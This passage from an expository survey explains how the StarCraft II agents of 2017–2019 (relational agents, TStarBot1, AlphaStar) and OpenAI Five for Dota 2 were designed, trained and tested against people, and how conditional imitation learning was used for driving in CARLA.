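SC2LE also included seven mini-games, short scenarios that each test one part of StarCraft and have their own score. The best network matched or beat a DeepMind game tester in only three of them, although Vinyals and colleagues described their agents' level in the mini-games as comparable to a novice's. It scored lower in the other four. In Build Marines, which requires a small economy and is the closest to the full game, it scored 6 against the tester's 138, while a random search that tried many untrained networks and kept the best one scored 8.

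A year later, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported much higher scores. Their network reduced its feature layers to an 8×8 grid and treated each of the 64 cells as a possible object. It then used self-attention to relate the cells to one another:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

For each cell, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. Q, K and V are tables that hold these lists for all 64 cells, and d is the length of a key. The network compares a cell's query with every cell's key to get weights, which the softmax function scales so that they add up to 1. The cell then receives the weighted average of all the values. The network can therefore relate two distant units in one step, whereas a convolution combines only neighbouring cells.

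The table shows average scores. The control agent had the same design as the relational agent, except that it used extra convolutional layers instead of self-attention.

| Mini-game | Novice | Grandmaster | Best network of 2017 | Relational agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move To Beacon | 26 | 28 | 26 | 27 | 27 |
| Collect Mineral Shards | 133 | 177 | 104 | 196 | 187 |
| Find And Defeat Zerglings | 46 | 61 | 49 | 62 | 61 |
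| Defeat Roaches | 41 | 215 | 101 | 303 | 295 |
| Defeat Zerglings And Banelings | 729 | 727 | 96 | 736 | 602 |
| Collect Minerals And Gas | 6,880 | 7,566 | 3,978 | 4,906 | 5,055 |
| Build Marines | 138 | 133 | 6 | 123 | 120 |

The relational agent outscored a grandmaster, a player at professional level, in four mini-games. Two of the margins were small (62 to 61 and 736 to 727), and in one of those two the novice had also beaten the grandmaster. The agent won clearly at collecting shards and fighting roaches, which mainly reward quick, precise control. It scored below both human players in the two mini-games about building an economy.

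Self-attention explains only part of the improvement. The control agent also beat the grandmaster in two mini-games, and it did better than the relational agent in Collect Minerals And Gas. Zambaldi and colleagues trained both agents for 10 billion steps, compared with 600 million in 2017, and used a better learning algorithm. The evidence for self-attention is stronger in Box-World, a puzzle they designed in which the agent must open locked boxes in the right order. After training on sequences of up to four boxes, the relational agent solved more than 88% of puzzles with sequences of six to ten. The control agent solved 5% of those with six and none of the longer ones.

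### Hand-built actions

Sun and colleagues at Tencent made the full game learnable by simplifying the actions. The timing of a roach warren matters a great deal, but it makes little difference which worker builds it or exactly where. The team therefore defined 165 high-level actions, such as "build a roach warren", and hand-coded the details, such as picking a random worker and a valid site. The code also offered the network only actions that the rules allowed at that moment.

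The map was divided into nine zones, with a tenth covering the whole map. This gave 100 combat actions of the form "units in zone X attack zone Y". Individual soldiers followed a fixed rule of firing at the nearest enemy and retreating when their health was low.

The learning agent TStarBot1 received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After about 30 million frames of training, it won at least 75% of its games against the second of the ten levels of built-in opponent. It reached the same rate against the tenth level after about 3.5 billion frames. The top three levels cheat, for example by seeing the whole map or collecting extra resources.

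The SC2LE agents had failed with the same kind of reward, so TStarBot1's hand-built actions probably explain much of its success. The comparison isn't controlled, however, because TStarBot1 also used different algorithms and received data on individual units, which the program summarised as coarse maps and counts. It played only Zerg against Zerg on a single map. Vinyals and colleagues had warned that the built-in opponents follow narrow strategies that are easy to exploit, so beating them is weak evidence of strength against people.

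### OpenAI Five's inputs and actions

OpenAI Five combined hand-written rules with learning on a far larger scale. Five copies of one network, with identical parameters, each controlled one of the team's heroes, the characters that players control in Dota 2. The copies received almost the same input, plus a signal identifying the hero to control, and each kept its own LSTM memory. The network had about 159 million parameters, 84% of them in the LSTM.

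Most of the network's roughly 16,000 input values described 189 units. For each unit, they included its position, facing direction, speed and attack damage, as well as its health over the last 16 steps. For heroes, the network also received details such as their abilities and the items they carried. Other inputs included a small grid of the nearby terrain and a coarse map of the whole area. When an enemy hero moved out of sight, the network kept receiving the data from when the hero was last visible.

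An action had a main part, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, and up to three parameters: a delay of zero to three frames, a target from among the 189 units, and a position on a 9×9 grid around a unit. With up to 30 main actions, this makes 30 × 4 × 189 × 81, or about 1.8 million, combinations. Hand-written filters removed main actions that were impossible at that moment.

To simplify the game, Berner and colleagues limited OpenAI Five to 17 of the 117 heroes and barred both teams from using items that let a player control several units at once. They also used scripts to decide which items to buy, which abilities to improve and how to use the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop. The network reacted to new events after 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the 250 milliseconds they cite as typical for people.

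### Rewards and self-play

The network trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization). Like A3C, it makes an action more likely if the result was better than expected, but it limits how far a single round of training can change the policy. Let k be the action's new probability divided by its old one, and let A be the advantage, the amount by which the result exceeded the estimate. PPO maximises the average of:

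min( k · A, clip(k, 0.8, 1.2) · A )

The clip function keeps k between 0.8 and 1.2. If a successful action had a probability of 10%, raising it to 12% improves this objective, but raising it further does not. The limit keeps one lucky game from changing the policy too much.

Each hero received 5 points for a win, 0.006 for each unit of gold and 6 for destroying a barracks, and lost 1 for dying. Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so the later stages would have produced most of the reward and dominated training. Berner and colleagues therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After 30 minutes, destroying a barracks earned 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3. They also subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes, so that one team's gain was always the other's loss.

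Another setting, which they called team spirit (τ), determined how much of the reward the heroes shared. If a hero earned ρ and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received:

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

If one hero earns 1 point and the others nothing, τ = 0.3 gives that hero 0.76 and each teammate 0.06, while τ = 1 gives all five 0.2. A low τ makes it clearer early in training which hero's action earned the reward, so the researchers started at 0.3 and raised it to 1.

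In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues based the agent's reward only on whether it won or lost. The agent learned far more slowly but still came to beat a hand-written program consistently. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent could also have reached professional level without the extra rewards.

The team set γ very close to 1 to connect early decisions with late rewards. They measured how far ahead the agent looked using the horizon H = T / (1 − γ), where T is the 0.133 seconds between actions. During training, they lengthened H from 1 to 14 minutes. In separate tests with a trained agent, longer horizons raised its win rate, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes).

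The agent played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, because an agent trained only against its latest version can forget how to handle other strategies. Early in training, agents were too weak to kill Roshan, a powerful monster that carries valuable rewards, and learned to avoid him. Berner and colleagues then randomized his health, sometimes setting it close to zero, so that agents could learn that killing him was worthwhile.

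### Surgery and compute

The main training run lasted from June 2018 to April 2019. During that time, the game's publisher changed the rules and the team added new inputs and actions. Restarting after each change would have cost too much, so the team modified the trained network in a procedure they called surgery.

Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, where x is the input and W is a table of weights. To add new inputs, the team appended the new values to x and columns of zeros to W. The zeros cancelled the new inputs at first, so the network played exactly as before. Training then changed the zeros if the new inputs were useful. When the team doubled the size of the LSTM, they used small random numbers instead, because with zeros the new parts would all have remained identical.

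Surgery let the team keep developing the system without restarting training. They performed more than 20 surgeries, including one for a new version of the game shortly before the match against the world champions. Afterwards they trained a new network, Rerun, from scratch on the final version. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the computation used to train OpenAI Five, and it won over 98% of its games against that network.

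Adjusting OpenAI Five's parameters took about 770 petaflop/s-days, or 770 days at 10¹⁵ calculations per second. This was only about 30% of the total cost, because the team also had to run the games on 80,000 to 172,800 CPUs and compute the agents' actions. In smaller tests, using each piece of data two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning. OpenAI Five depended on a constant supply of new games, unlike DQN, which could reuse data from its replay memory many times.

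### Matches against people

In early August 2018, OpenAI Five won two of three games against a team of commentators, then lost two of three to the professional team Team Secret. Later that month it lost both of its games at The International, the Dota 2 world championship, to paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese veterans. All five defeats lasted more than 35 minutes, whereas every win up to that point had taken less than 32. This fits the early style Berner and colleagues describe, in which OpenAI Five sought large group fights instead of collecting resources. It won quickly if it gained an early lead, but opponents who avoided those fights could get well ahead, and it had no way to catch up.

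With further training, OpenAI Five learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind. It won all ten of its recorded games against three professional teams between October 2018 and February 2019. On 13 April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, in games of 38 and 21 minutes.

OG had to choose from the same 17 heroes. OpenAI Five chose its heroes with a separate program that used the network's estimated chance of winning each of the 4.9 million possible match-ups. After OG's first pick in the first game, OpenAI Five's estimate of its own chances rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. Although these figures are the system's own, the rise suggests that some of its advantage came from having better information about the reduced set of heroes.

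Later that month, the public could play against OpenAI Five for four days in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but this figure includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, some before play began. Without the abandoned games, its win rate was 99.0%.

Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams beat it, winning 42 games in total. Berner and colleagues had opened the system to the public partly to see whether unusual tactics could beat it repeatedly, but they do not describe how these teams won. They do report two weaknesses, though neither explains the Arena defeats. Early versions had trouble when they fell behind, and the agent handled the hero Earthshaker's Fissure ability poorly because of its geometry.

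### The argument over structured observations

The main argument for giving a network game data, and the reason for OpenAI Five's design, is that the network can use computation for strategy instead of vision. Structured data also makes learning easier. Mnih and colleagues compared DQN with HyperNEAT, an earlier method that evolved networks to play Atari games. HyperNEAT scored higher in all seven games when a hand-built detector gave it the type and location of each object than when it received a colour-coded map of the screen.

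The same comparison shows that the learning method can matter more than the input. DQN used only pixels, yet its best score was higher than that of the detector version of HyperNEAT in six of the seven games.

The main argument against structured data is that deciding where to look is part of playing the game. In 800,000 recorded StarCraft II games, camera movements made up 43% of all human actions. SC2LE also offered a list of every visible unit, which let an agent play without a camera and control each unit directly. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that people regard this as "cheating" when comparing a program with human players, because it gives the program much more information and allows superhuman precision.

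It is also hard to ensure that the data contains only what a person could know. Berner and colleagues list the removal of "cheating" observations on 18 August 2018, after OpenAI Five had played several games against people. Engineers also have to update the data whenever the game changes. Most of the surgeries on OpenAI Five changed its inputs, while a network that received the screen could have kept the same input format when a new item appeared.

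SC2LE's feature layers were a compromise, since the agent did not have to recognise objects but still had to move a camera. They also took little computation to produce, and on large maps most of the computing time went into simulating the game. The compromise partly answered the objection about attention but left open whether a network could learn the game from its actual pictures. Vinyals and colleagues planned to add rendered images so that researchers could test this. DeepMind's next StarCraft agent, AlphaStar, used a list of units instead, and agents for other games returned to rendered frames starting in 2022.

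## AlphaStar and human StarCraft II players, 2019 onwards

On 24 January 2019, DeepMind broadcast recordings of ten StarCraft II games in which AlphaStar had beaten two professional players. During the same broadcast, a newer version lost a live game. It had to view the map through a camera, as people do, so its loss started an argument about why the earlier agents had won. Later that year, DeepMind tested AlphaStar again on the public game servers, under tighter limits.

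### Ten wins and one loss

AlphaStar played the ten recorded games in December 2018. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), it beat Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, 5–0, and after another week of training it beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by the same score. StarCraft II has three factions, or races: Terran, Protoss and Zerg. To save training time, DeepMind prepared AlphaStar only for Protoss against Protoss, and every game used that matchup on a single map. MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, but TLO normally played Zerg.

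The December agents read a list of units and their properties directly from the game. The game hid areas outside their own units' sight, as it does for human players, but the agents received every visible unit on the map at once, as if the camera had zoomed all the way out.

The players also faced a different agent in each game, so a weakness that MaNa noticed in one game might not exist in the next. DeepMind chose the agents from a population it had trained against one another for 14 days.

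MaNa played his live game against a prototype that had to move a camera and had trained for only seven days. GamesBeat's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI sweeps StarCraft II pros in head-to-head match* reports that it had about 20 years of playing experience, compared with 200 for the earlier agents. The prototype relied on a large group of Stalkers, a type of ground unit. MaNa scouted this and overpowered them with Immortals, according to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report and discussion on the StarCraft site TL.net. He also harassed the prototype with a Warp Prism, a flying transport that can drop units inside an enemy base, and it never found a good response.

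### Strategy or speed

DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar won its ten games through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or its wider view. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. On DeepMind's internal rating scale, an agent restricted to a camera view was almost as strong as one without that restriction.

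Critics replied that AlphaStar had superhuman speed and precision, as Scientific American reported. A player's average speed over a whole game can hide this, because a short battle may decide the result. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) therefore measured the players' fastest five-second bursts. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at 495 actions per minute and MaNa at 615. But MaNa reached his peak early, by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them any orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, where it moved units individually, picked off the most vulnerable enemies and used special abilities to disable others.

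Korzekwa also examined 15 games between human professionals. Their peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350 APM, and he found no clear case above about 450. One professional won with a combat peak of 215. AlphaStar exceeded 400 APM in combat on 14 occasions. Even in its slowest win against MaNa, it peaked at just under 500 APM, or about 40 precise orders in five seconds.

Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but that this was harder to prove than many critics assumed. He had to judge which moments counted as combat, and his software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds. Five days after the broadcast, DeepMind partly conceded the point by adding a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either human player's. There is therefore strong evidence that AlphaStar had an advantage in battle, but nobody measured how many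 of the ten games it would have won without that advantage.

The live game doesn't settle the matter, because the prototype had both a camera and less training, and MaNa had already played five games against AlphaStar. Korzekwa thought the camera and the short training were the main causes of the loss. The prototype seemed less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map. It had also trained for only about as long as the agents that played TLO, which lost 94% of their training games against the agents that later played MaNa. He could not rule out that all the agents shared the prototype's weakness against harassment, since an agent learns to counter that tactic only if its training opponents use it.

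One game is also weak evidence of the agent's strength. A poster in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* expected the camera version to win six or seven games out of ten. An agent that wins seven games out of ten would lose a single game 30% of the time, and one that wins three out of ten would lose it 70% of the time. The loss is therefore only about 2.3 times as likely for the weaker agent as for the stronger one.

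### From a list of units to an action

In October 2019, Vinyals and colleagues described a new version of AlphaStar in *Nature*. It could play all three races, with a separate network for each, and it had to use the in-game camera. Its input was still data from the game. A 2016 survey had asked AI researchers when a program that saw only video of the screen would beat the best StarCraft players, and Korzekwa points out that AlphaStar did not meet the video-only condition.

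The network turns its input into an action in four steps:

1. A transformer, a network built from layers of self-attention, processes the list of up to 512 units and objects. It relates each unit to all the others, much as the relational agent of 2018 related the cells of its grid.
2. A convolutional network processes the overview map. What the designers call scatter connections place the transformer's numbers for each unit at that unit's position on the map, so the network can combine what a unit is with the terrain around it.
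3. An LSTM combines this information with game statistics, such as the player's resources, and with its memory of earlier steps.
4. The network chooses the parts of the action in order: the type of action, how long to wait before looking again, which units should act, and their target.

Each choice depends on the ones before it. If the parts of an action are a¹ to aⁿ, the probability of the whole action is:

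π(a | s, z) = π(a¹ | s, z) · π(a² | a¹, s, z) · … · π(aⁿ | a¹, …, aⁿ⁻¹, s, z)

In AlphaStar, s is the history of the game and z is a summary of a strategy. The next part of training uses z. Unlike the first agents in DeepMind's StarCraft environment, AlphaStar can choose "attack" first, then soldiers instead of workers, then a target those soldiers can reach.

AlphaStar selects units with a pointer network, which chooses from the items in its input list. An ordinary output layer has a fixed set of options, but the units in a StarCraft game change during play. The pointer network compares its current state with the numbers representing each unit and gives each unit a probability of being selected.

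AlphaStar has 139 million weights but needs only 55 million to play, because some parts, such as those that estimate the return, are used only in training. The finished agent ran on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

### Learning to imitate people

Training began with behaviour cloning on the 971,000 recorded games. For each recorded action, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the player's choice. A probability of 25% gives a loss of −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, and a probability of 80% gives a loss of about 0.22.

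Averaging over many players can mix their different plans. If half of them attack early and the other half build up their economy, a network that copies each decision separately may begin one plan and then drift into the other. Vinyals and colleagues therefore summarised each player's strategy in a statistic, z, and gave it to the network as an extra input. z contains the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in order, and a record of which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. They set z to zero in 10% of cases so that the network also learned to play without a prescribed strategy.

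The team trained the network further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. This raised its win rate against Elite, a strong built-in opponent, from 87% to 96% in Protoss games. The imitation agents could build every unit in the game and varied their strategies between games.

On Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service, the imitation agents reached an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. This was notable for behaviour cloning, because small errors can compound over the thousands of actions in a game. But the agents were still far from professional level, and they had no way to find better moves than those in the recordings.

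### Keeping human strategies during reinforcement learning

An agent can improve its existing strategies by trial and error much more easily than it can discover new ones. *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis by one of the system's designers, gives the example of the Banshee, an aircraft that can become invisible. To use it well, a player must scout the enemy's defences, construct a series of buildings, produce the aircraft, research its cloak, and then attack and retreat at the right moments. A player who misses any of these steps does worse than one who never tries the plan.

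AlphaStar therefore starts reinforcement learning with the parameters of the imitation policy, and a penalty keeps it close to that policy throughout. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) ), summed over all actions a

If p gives two actions 50% each and q gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It is zero if p and q are identical. The penalty is only one term in the total loss, so AlphaStar can still depart from human play if doing so wins enough games. But the penalty makes AlphaStar less likely to abandon a human strategy just because its first attempts at it failed.

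The statistic z provides a second incentive in some training games, where AlphaStar receives a z from a random human game and small extra rewards for following it. The reward for construction order depends on the edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn AlphaStar's list into the human one. The reward for matching the record of what appeared during the game depends on how many entries differ. Each of these rewards has a 25% chance of being active. In other games, the agent is free to choose its own strategy, as it was in all its public matches.

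### Learning from games by an older policy

AlphaStar's training data came from thousands of games running at the same time, and the policy had usually changed by the time the data reached the program that updated it. An action that suited the older policy may not suit the current one. V-trace, a method from earlier research, corrects for this by weighting each update:

ρ = min( π_now(a | s, z) / π_then(a | s, z), 1 )

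If the older policy chose an action 20% of the time and the current one would choose it 5% of the time, ρ is 0.25 and the action counts a quarter as much. If the current policy is more likely to choose it, ρ is capped at 1.

V-trace also multiplies such ratios together when it carries later results back to earlier actions. Ten ratios of 0.5 multiply to about 0.001, so a result ten steps later would have almost no effect. This is wasteful in StarCraft, where many actions have nearly the same outcome, such as sending a unit to either of two adjacent points. Vinyals and colleagues kept V-trace for the policy but left the correction out when they trained V(s, z), the network's estimate of the return.

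They trained V with TD(λ), or temporal difference learning. With AlphaStar's discount factor of 1, its target for V at step t is:

Gₜ = rₜ + (1 − λ) · V(sₜ₊₁, z) + λ · Gₜ₊₁

The target is the reward plus the next estimate when λ = 0, and the actual result of the game when λ = 1. Values in between combine the estimates from many later steps, so the target varies less than the final result and depends less on any single estimate.

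The team also introduced an upgoing policy update, UPGO, to learn from good play in games that the agent went on to lose. It follows the recorded game forward as long as each next action was at least as good as the network expected. At the first worse action, it stops and uses the estimate from just before that action:

- if the next action was at least as good as expected, Gₜᵁ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁ᵁ
- otherwise, Gₜᵁ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁, z)

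Suppose the network values four successive situations at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, and the agent then loses, for a result of −1. The first two actions improved the position, but the third was a blunder. The first action did 1.2 worse than expected if judged by the final result. UPGO stops before the blunder and gives the first action a return of 0.6, which is 0.4 better than expected, so training makes that action more likely.

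In tests against a fixed set of opponents, an agent trained with V-trace alone won 49% of its games. Adding TD(λ) raised this to 73%, and adding UPGO as well raised it to 82%. During training, the value function, V, also received the opponent's observations, which made its estimates more accurate. Without these observations the win rate was only 22%, a larger difference than TD(λ) or UPGO made. The policy never received them, so AlphaStar did not need them to play.

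### The league

An agent that trains only against its current self can keep cycling through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays rock will learn to switch to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. StarCraft strategies can beat one another in similar cycles. Playing against all earlier versions avoids this, but it wastes many games on opponents that the agent always beats.

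Vinyals and colleagues therefore kept a league of frozen copies of their agents and selected opponents according to how often the agent in training beat them. If x is the agent's win rate against an opponent, the opponent's weight is:

f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ

The exponent p controls how strongly the selection favours difficult opponents. Suppose p is 2 and the league has three opponents, which the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. Dividing each by the total of 0.90 gives selection probabilities of about 1%, 28% and 71%.

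An agent that plays mostly against much stronger opponents may lose every game and learn little. Agents in that position used the weight x(1 − x) instead, which is highest at a win rate of 50%. With this weight, the probabilities in the same example would be 18%, 50% and 32%.

The league had three types of agent:

- Main agents, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past members of the league, chosen with the first weight. The rest went to old main agents they could no longer beat and to past main exploiters.
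- Main exploiters, also one for each race, trained against the main agents to find their weaknesses. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, a copy joined the league and the exploiter started again from the imitation policy.
- League exploiters, two for each race, looked for strategies that no member of the league could beat. After saving a copy, they started again with a probability of 25%.

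An exploiter's purpose was to expose a weakness that a main agent could then correct, so it could succeed with a trick that would fail against most opponents. A second DeepMind post titled *AlphaStar*, from October 2019, compares the main agent to a player whose friends practise particular strategies against them.

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much the exploiters helped in a simplified test with only Protoss agents on one map. On their rating scale, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to win about 84% of games. Main agents trained without exploiters were rated 1,540, those trained with main exploiters 1,693, and those trained with both types 1,824. Another test showed that ratings don't always reveal forgetting. Pure self-play was rated 1,519, almost the same as the mixed method's 1,540, but its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with about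 70% for the other methods.

Training lasted 44 days. Each of the 12 agents used 32 of Google's TPU chips, and almost 900 saved players joined the league. Among the Protoss players, the team found around 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that consisted entirely of main agents. Newer main agents usually beat older ones, which suggests that they were improving rather than cycling through the same strategies. But all of these opponents came from the same training process, and a human player might try something that none of them had learned.

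### A fairer interface

Choi argues that changing how a program interacts with a game can change the problem the program has to solve. Chess without a time limit becomes mostly brute-force search. With a microsecond per move, success depends on fast code, and there is hardly any time to plan. He concludes that a research interface should resemble the human one, allow the full range of play and suit a neural network. These aims can conflict, as they do in AlphaStar's list of units.

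For the *Nature* version, the team set three main limits, with advice from professional players and Blizzard.

AlphaStar's camera covered only part of the map. Outside it, AlphaStar received an enemy unit's position, owner and display status, but not details such as its health. It also had to move the camera before some actions, such as placing a building. Unlike a human player, it could still select any group of its units anywhere on the map, and it could target points outside the camera more accurately than a person can.

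AlphaStar could carry out at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, or 264 per minute. Moving the camera counted as one of these actions. The game's counter can record one AlphaStar action as up to three, because it counts selecting a unit, choosing an ability and choosing a target separately. By that counter, AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 259 actions per minute (APM) on Battle.net, depending on its race, and human players averaged between 234 and 317. Humans also had higher peaks, but Korzekwa showed that these often consist of unnecessary key presses. He found more direct evidence of a change in games that players believed they had played against AlphaStar in mid-2019. In the games he examined, its rate never rose above 380 APM, and it did not reach that peak in combat.

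Delays were the third limit. Processing and communication added about 110 milliseconds between an observation and the resulting action, on top of the wait that AlphaStar set before each new observation.

TLO thought the new version was fair and that its control, though excellent, did not seem superhuman. He knew the game well enough to tell, but he had advised the team and co-authored the paper.

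### What the limits cost

Vinyals and colleagues tested how the camera affected agents trained only by imitation. The agent beat the built-in Elite opponent in 96% of games without a camera and 87% with one. This supports the critics' view that seeing everything at once was a real advantage. The test doesn't measure the advantage in the matches against MaNa, where the agents had also been trained by reinforcement learning and the opponent was far stronger.

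Agents trained with action limits much lower than the standard one played worse, as expected from the argument about speed. Agents trained with higher limits also played worse, which was less expected. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have spent more of their training perfecting their control of individual units and less learning different strategies. These agents were trained briefly and played against other agents, so the result does not contradict Korzekwa's finding that bursts of speed helped AlphaStar win battles against people.

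The same simplified set-up showed how much AlphaStar depended on human data:

| Training method | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the strategy statistic z | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts has a rating of 0 and the easiest built-in opponent has 418, so the agent without human data remained extremely weak. Starting from the imitation policy helped greatly, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points unless a KL penalty kept the agent close to human play. Human games evidently gave AlphaStar a good start and also kept it practising strategies it would otherwise have dropped. The test does not prove that learning without human data is impossible, because every agent had the same limited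 amount of training. OpenAI Five had learned Dota 2 without human games, though it received intermediate rewards and played a simplified version of the game.

### Grandmaster on the public servers

The team tested AlphaStar on Battle.net at three stages of its training. Opponents had agreed that they might be matched with it, but it played under anonymous account names. With each race, it played 30 games after imitation alone, 60 after 27 days of league training, and another 30 after 44 days.

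AlphaStar's final agents reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, the highest league on Battle.net, and above those of 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. AlphaStar played the full game of StarCraft II, while OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2.

Thirty games is a small sample. Against equally strong opponents, luck alone would typically shift a win rate by about nine percentage points over 30 games, or about 130 rating points. This hardly affects the conclusion that AlphaStar was far better than most players, but it makes exact comparisons among top players unreliable.

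Ranking above 99.8% of players does not show that AlphaStar was better than the best professionals. TLO's rating was about 6,336, and Blizzard's rating formula would give him a 54% chance of beating AlphaStar's Protoss, 69% against its Terran and 81% against its Zerg. The camera prototype of January had exceeded 7,000 on DeepMind's internal scale and then lost to MaNa. The agents and conditions were different, so the ratings are not directly comparable, but a rating earned mostly against other agents may not predict results against people.

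Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the Battle.net test did not directly measure whether players could exploit AlphaStar if they faced it repeatedly. Anonymity made the test more like ordinary play, but it kept opponents from studying AlphaStar and returning with a plan. The team stopped the second round of testing early because the accounts had lost their anonymity after 50 games.

Some evidence suggests that players might have learned to beat AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Players who thought they had met AlphaStar shared recordings in which it trapped its own units behind its buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck, or kept using a failing tactic. Korzekwa compared these mistakes to the one that MaNa had exploited in January. The recordings predate the final test, so later training may have removed some of these faults, but MaNa said in October that he could still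 spot some of the system's weaknesses. Neither these examples nor the 99.8% figure establishes how often a determined player could have beaten the final agent.

### Later StarCraft II agents

Several later agents also learned from game data, and their designers tried to use less computation than AlphaStar or to reduce its weaknesses. Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) reported in *SCC* that their agent needed roughly a tenth of AlphaStar's computation. It beat Grandmaster players in test matches and professional players at a live event.

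*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces ROA-Star, which gives the league's exploiters specific goals. This helps them find weaknesses that AlphaStar's exploiters could miss. The agents also learn to infer an opponent's strategy during the game and respond to it. These changes address the kind of failure that MaNa exploited, but the exploiters still cover only the strategies that the training process can produce.

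Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) removed the league in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, a benchmark for agents that learn only from recorded human games. Their best agents won 90% of games against AlphaStar's earlier behaviour-cloning agent, so better use of recordings can produce a much stronger agent than the earlier imitation did.

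## How imitation-trained drivers failed, 2017–2021

AlphaStar's designers gave it a summary of each human player's strategy because a network that copies many players can mix their plans. A network that copies drivers has the same problem at a junction, where two drivers with identical views may turn in opposite directions. Researchers solved this problem early on, but they also found failures that training on more recordings did not fix and sometimes made worse.

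### The same view, different turns

Behaviour cloning works only if the observation determines the driver's action. Suppose half the drivers in the recordings turn left at a T-junction, with a steering value of −0.5, and half turn right, with +0.5. The squared error is lowest if the network outputs the average, 0, which would take the car straight ahead and off the road. ALVINN's steering had swung from side to side at a fork, and PilotNet's engineers had the human driver handle turns from one road onto another. Even if the network always took one of the roads, passengers would have no way to choose their destination.

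Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, added a route command. They reasoned that a driver's action a depends on the observation o and also on intentions that a camera cannot record. A command c supplies the part of those intentions that matters at a junction, and the network F trains to minimise:

L(θ) = E[ ℓ(F(o, c; θ), a) ]

While recording, the driver pressed a button to indicate one of four commands: follow the road, or go left, right or straight at the next intersection. When the network drove, a route planner supplied the commands. The network received the command, the car's speed and the image from a front camera, and it output steering and acceleration.

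The team tried two designs. In the first, the command was an ordinary input, which the network could learn to ignore. In the second, the command selected one of four output branches:

F(o, cⁱ) = Aⁱ(J(o))

J is the shared part that processes the image and speed, and Aⁱ is the branch for command i. Each branch trains only on examples with its own command, so the command always affects the output.

A person produced the training data by driving for two hours in CARLA, a simulator of city streets. For about 12 minutes, software pushed the steering gradually off course and the driver corrected it. The training labels contained only the driver's own steering, so the network learned the corrections but not the drift. The team also varied the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the images and blanked out small patches.

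Each network drove 50 test trips per town, each to a destination at least a kilometre away. The table shows the share of trips completed in time.

| Network | Town 1 (used in training) | Town 2 (new) |
|---|---|---|
| No command | 20% | 26% |
| Direction of the destination instead of a command | 24% | 30% |
| Command as an ordinary input | 78% | 52% |
| Command selects a branch | 88% | 64% |
| Branches, without the steering disturbances | 56% | 22% |
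| Branches, without the varied images | 80% | 0% |

The network without a command had no information about its destination, so its low score is unsurprising. The network in the second row received the exact direction of the destination at every step, but it eventually left the road by steering straight towards it.

The team also built a truck at one-fifth scale and drove it through a residential area with 14 intersections. The branched network missed no turns and needed an average of 0.67 interventions per run over three runs. A version trained without the steering disturbances missed 24% of the turns and needed 8.67 interventions.

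Engineers kept this remedy, and the camera-only networks that Guan and colleagues described in 2026 may still take a route command as input. The command specifies only which road to take, not whether the driver intends to wait behind a parked van or pass it.

### New weather and a new town

CARLA (Car Learning to Act) is an open-source driving simulator built on a commercial game engine. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced it in *CARLA* (2017) because few research groups could afford to train and test real cars, and some situations, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage. The simulator draws the view from the car's cameras and moves the car according to the network's commands. It can also supply privileged information, such as the exact position of every road user. The first version had two towns, with 2.9 and 1.4 km of road, and 18 combinations of weather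 and light.

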